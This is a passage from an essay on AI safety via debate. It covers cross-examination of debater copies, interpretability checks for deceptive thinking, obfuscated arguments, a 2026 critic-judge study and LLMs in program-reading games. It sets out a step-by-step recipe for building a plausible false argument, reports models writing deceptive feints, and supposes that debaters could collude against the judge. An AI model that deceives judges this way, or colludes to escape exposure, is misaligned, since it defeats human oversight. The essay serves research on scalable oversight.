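3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters.
4. The questioner may ask the same question several times, perhaps ten.
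5. The questioner chooses an answer to show the judge, along with the question, in place of an argument of its own.

In Barnes and colleagues' example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to the debater's claim that five of them are no greater than 10, when only four are: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The debater gets five by counting two primes "between 5 and 10" and three up to 5.

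The honest debater asks a copy what "between 5 and 10" means in symbols, and the copy answers "greater than 5 and at most 10". Only 7 fits, so the honest debater attacks the count of two. If the copy had included 5, the count of two would have been right, but the addition would have counted 5 twice, so the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead. Either way, it knows where the error is before it chooses what to challenge.

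In the lighthouse debate, the honest debater could question copies of its opponent from just after the opening speech. It might ask, "What fuel was in the house that night, and where?" If the opponent hasn't settled on a story, some copies may say there was none, some may mention paraffin in the cellar, and some may say that Quill had sold the oil. The honest debater can then show the judge two conflicting answers. If the opponent has already decided on paraffin, all the copies may say so. The honest debater then knows the false story in advance and can look for evidence against it.

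Which of these happens may depend on whether the system restores the opponent's scratchpad along with the copy. If it does, the copies can all use the note about paraffin to give the same false explanation; otherwise, each has to make one up from scratch.

Questions about facts also disadvantage the honest side less than open scratchpads do. An honest debater can look up the four cans each time and give the same answer without revealing its next argument. If the questioner asks about tactics, such as the weakest point in the honest debater's case, the copy can decline to answer.

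The rule that lets the questioner pick one answer out of ten is risky, though. Suppose an honest debater misreads the question or otherwise slips 5 per cent of the time. If its answers are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the ten contains a slip, and its opponent can show the judge that one. Showing the judge all ten answers would reduce this problem, because the judge could distinguish a single slip from a split such as six answers of "paraffin" and four of "sold".

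Cross-examination also strengthens debate in theory. Suppose a computation takes 2ⁿ steps, and each intermediate state is too long to write out in the debate. The dishonest debater claims a false final state and describes the earlier ones vaguely. One reading of the middle state may follow from the start and another may lead to the end, while no reading does both. Without cross-examination, the honest debater can't tell which half to challenge.

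With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of its opponent from the start of the debate for any single bit of any state in the computation. If the copies usually agree on each bit, their answers together form a complete computation, which must contain a wrong step because it ends in the wrong state. The honest debater can find that step by repeatedly halving the range of steps it searches. If the copies disagree, it can show the judge the contradiction.

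By this argument, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The argument assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that each can predict how the other would answer, since both are copies of one model.

### When the copy knows too much

Cross-examination works only if the copy has no access to the later part of the debate. If its input shows which part of its argument is under attack, the copy can choose whichever reading is convenient, as the original would.

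The question itself can give this away. From "Did the cans hold paraffin?", the copy can infer that the cans have come up. But the leak is limited, because the copy can base its answer only on the question and what it already had. If it gives one meaning when asked about the count and another when asked about the addition, the honest debater can ask both questions and show the judge both answers. Neutral questions, such as the one about fuel in the house, reveal less.

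Leaks from elsewhere are more serious. Some systems now keep a model's reasoning from one turn to the next, so an experimenter would have to restore the debater's text exactly as it stood at the earlier point. If later reasoning gets into the copy's prompt, the copy can adjust its answer without contradicting itself.

Human debaters can't forget the rest of a debate, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes for forgetting. In one, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If Ann suspects that Ben has changed the meaning of an earlier statement, she can challenge his answer. Ben's partner reads the debate only up to that statement and answers the same question. Ann's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and tries to guess which came from Ben's partner. If the guess is right, Ann's team wins. A random guess is right half the time, so a rule like this needs a penalty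 for failed challenges.

In the other substitute, the debaters go back to the earlier statement whenever an answer surprises the questioner. The debater who gave the answer commits to it, and they resume the debate from that statement. This relies on good faith, because a debater who is losing could keep sending the debate back.

Even when nothing leaks, a copy can evade a question by calling it badly framed. The honest debater can show this reply to the judge and argue that its opponent shouldn't be allowed to rely on the claim later. Barnes and colleagues hope this is enough, but they think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

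### Pointing into another model's thoughts

A copy's answer is still something the model chose to write. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving wants a debater, Bob, to be able to show from inside his opponent Alice's network that she thought one thing and said another. Any debater could make that accusation, and a judge can't test it without interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents. A scratchpad helps only partly, because the judge can confirm what Alice wrote there but not that it influenced what she said in the debate.

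Irving also expects an advanced model to have advanced thoughts, which might take something like a debate to describe. For example, Bob could say that a pattern in Alice's network represents a plan to deceive. If Alice denied it, the judge would have to decide a question that may be harder than the original one.

In a 2020 version of debate, two copies of a model debate before a human judge, and each can cross-examine earlier versions of the other. Each can also use tools to inspect the other's internal activity and try to win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or catastrophic thinking.

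This version has at least two difficulties. First, it is meant to catch a model that is deceiving its developers, but the second debater has to defend an answer that it thinks is less likely to be right, so its internal activity may look deceptive even if it is only doing what the debate requires. One possible requirement is that a debater care only about winning the current debate, but this might be hard to enforce. Second, the debaters seem to need examples of deception to learn what it looks like inside a network, and producing those examples means training deceptive models.

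### Arguments whose author can't find the flaw

Open scratchpads, cross-examination and transparency tools can all expose something the dishonest debater knows. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is at fault. Exposing what the dishonest debater knows therefore doesn't reveal the faulty step, and the argument has so many steps that checking a few at random is unlikely to find it.

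Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be composite (not prime), although nobody has published its factors. The honest debater shows that a reliable test finds it composite. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks some number X, and says that there is no factor below X and none from X up to the square root. A composite number always has a prime factor no greater than its square root, so one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If it always could, it could factor the number by halving the range about a thousand times.

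The debate has the same structure as the prime-counting example from the 2018 proposal, except that Bob always knew which half to challenge.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular case would defeat debate, since the honest side might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They are more worried by arguments about ordinary physics, which their human debaters learned to build. The method is roughly this:

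1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Check that the sub-claim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that you could use it to support your answer even if it were false.
4. Argue that it is true and implies your answer, then repeat the process.

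If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent sub-claims of this kind are all true is about one in a thousand. So the debater can be nearly certain that its argument contains a false step without knowing where. The opponent can't find the false step by reading the debater's scratchpad either. Cross-examination doesn't help much, because the debater can define its terms clearly and give the same answers every time.

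The scratchpad might still reveal how the debater built the argument. A note such as "I don't know if this is true, but it sounds right" would be useful evidence of bad faith. But the judge can't rely on a mismatch between a debater's private reasons and its public argument, because an honest debater's scratchpad could show one too. Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest expert may know an answer by intuition or from long experience, and then have to construct a different argument that a layperson can follow.

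The two situations look alike to the judge, because in both one debater says that its long argument is probably sound and the other says that there must be an error somewhere. Some honest arguments already contained around 30 claims when Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of them, and the debaters' largest disagreement about any single end point was between roughly 100 and 96 per cent confidence. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater.

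Showing a debater's scratchpad to its opponent therefore works only against a deceptive debater that knows where its case is weak. The dishonest lighthouse debater knows this because it has read about the cans, but a debater in a technical field may know only that it is probably wrong. Elasky and colleagues mention a later theoretical proposal, prover–estimator debate, that aims to reduce this problem by changing the rules of the debate.

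### A critic whose reasoning both debaters saw

The 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues comes closest to testing open reasoning between debaters. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic thinks about the solution, then agrees or disagrees. According to the researchers' post, *when does debate help a weak judge*, both debaters can see the critic's reasons for its stance throughout the rest of the debate. They then write rebuttals at the same time, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right.

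The problems came from programming contests, mathematics and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles where the solver must infer a rule from a few grids. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 as a percentage. This score gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

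| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | GPT-OSS 120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
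| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | GPT-OSS 120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as gains over consultancy. Consultancy is a weak baseline in mathematics because the consultant's arguments misled the judge. With GPT-OSS, debate scored 6.4 points higher than consultancy but no higher than a judge who saw only the solution. Debate clearly beat the solution-only judge in four rows, by 5 to 19 points.

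In the paper on puzzles and code, the gains came when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. On code, the GPT-OSS judge checked the solution itself in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from the two formats without a critic. With a critic, it did so in 16 to 31 per cent and mostly summarised the arguments. The critic also helped less when the judge was stronger. Replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model cut debate's advantage over consultancy on code from 14.0 points to 3.3.

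Even the successful judges may have been following the critic more than checking it. The post reports that the 35B Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from question difficulty, since critics tend to make mistakes on harder questions. But the paper's high rates of checking cover only verdicts the judge got right, so they don't measure how carefully it checked a mistaken critic.

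The rebuttals changed the score by less than 2 points in seven of the eight rows and lowered it by 5 in the other. The proposer could use the critic's reasoning only in its rebuttals, so its access to that reasoning probably didn't affect the verdicts much.

That is weak evidence about opening scratchpads in an ordinary debate. The experiment didn't include a version in which the critic's reasoning stayed private. In the version without rebuttals, the judge also saw the critic's "stance and reasoning", so the proposer wasn't the only reader. The critic was also free to agree, so it seldom had a reason to hide what it thought. A critic that has to attack a solution it believes is correct would have much more to conceal. When a commenter on the post objected that the format "doesn't sound like adversarial debate" and was closer to a grader with some extra structure, the researchers accepted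 that it wasn't adversarial.

### Players who read each other's programs

Some games go further than open scratchpads and let each player read the program that will choose the other's moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write such programs for two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. Both get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and gain a point for any coin they collect, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

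Cooperation can be safe in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma if the players submit programs that can read each other. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3 points. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets only 1, because the programs no longer match and the other one defects too. Game theorists call a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player can score higher by changing only their own.

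The models could read programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave them 239 strategies written by people and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

They then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, play ten matches in a row and rewrite their programs between matches after seeing the opponent's last program. They told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. GPT-4o classified the changes. The copies told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they made much use of feints, meaning code that seemed designed mainly to mislead the other player. The copies that avoided deception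 mostly wrote defences. The deceptive players didn't do much better than their opponents.

The programs also relied less on reading the opponent's code after the first match. Models revised their programs in response to the opponent's earlier behavior, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple rules that reacted to the opponent's past moves. Debaters who can read each other's scratchpads might likewise learn to trust the scratchpads less than the speeches.

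The feints suggest that decoys are a real risk when a rival will read the text. A scratchpad is easier to fake than a program, because a debater can write one plan in it and follow another. The program chooses the moves, so a player who understands it knows what will happen, apart from any random choices. The models in this study also had something like a scratchpad, because each described its strategy in words before writing the code, but the other player never saw that description.

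The lessons about cooperation are harder to apply to debate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who can verify each other's intentions can raise their combined score from 2 points to 6. In a zero-sum debate the total is fixed, so the debaters have nothing to gain from trusting each other. If they did cooperate, it would probably be because the rewards weren't quite zero-sum. For example, both might lose points when an auditor finds a misleading argument. Reading each other's plans could then help them agree not to expose each other, and the judge would lose the main benefit of having an opponent.
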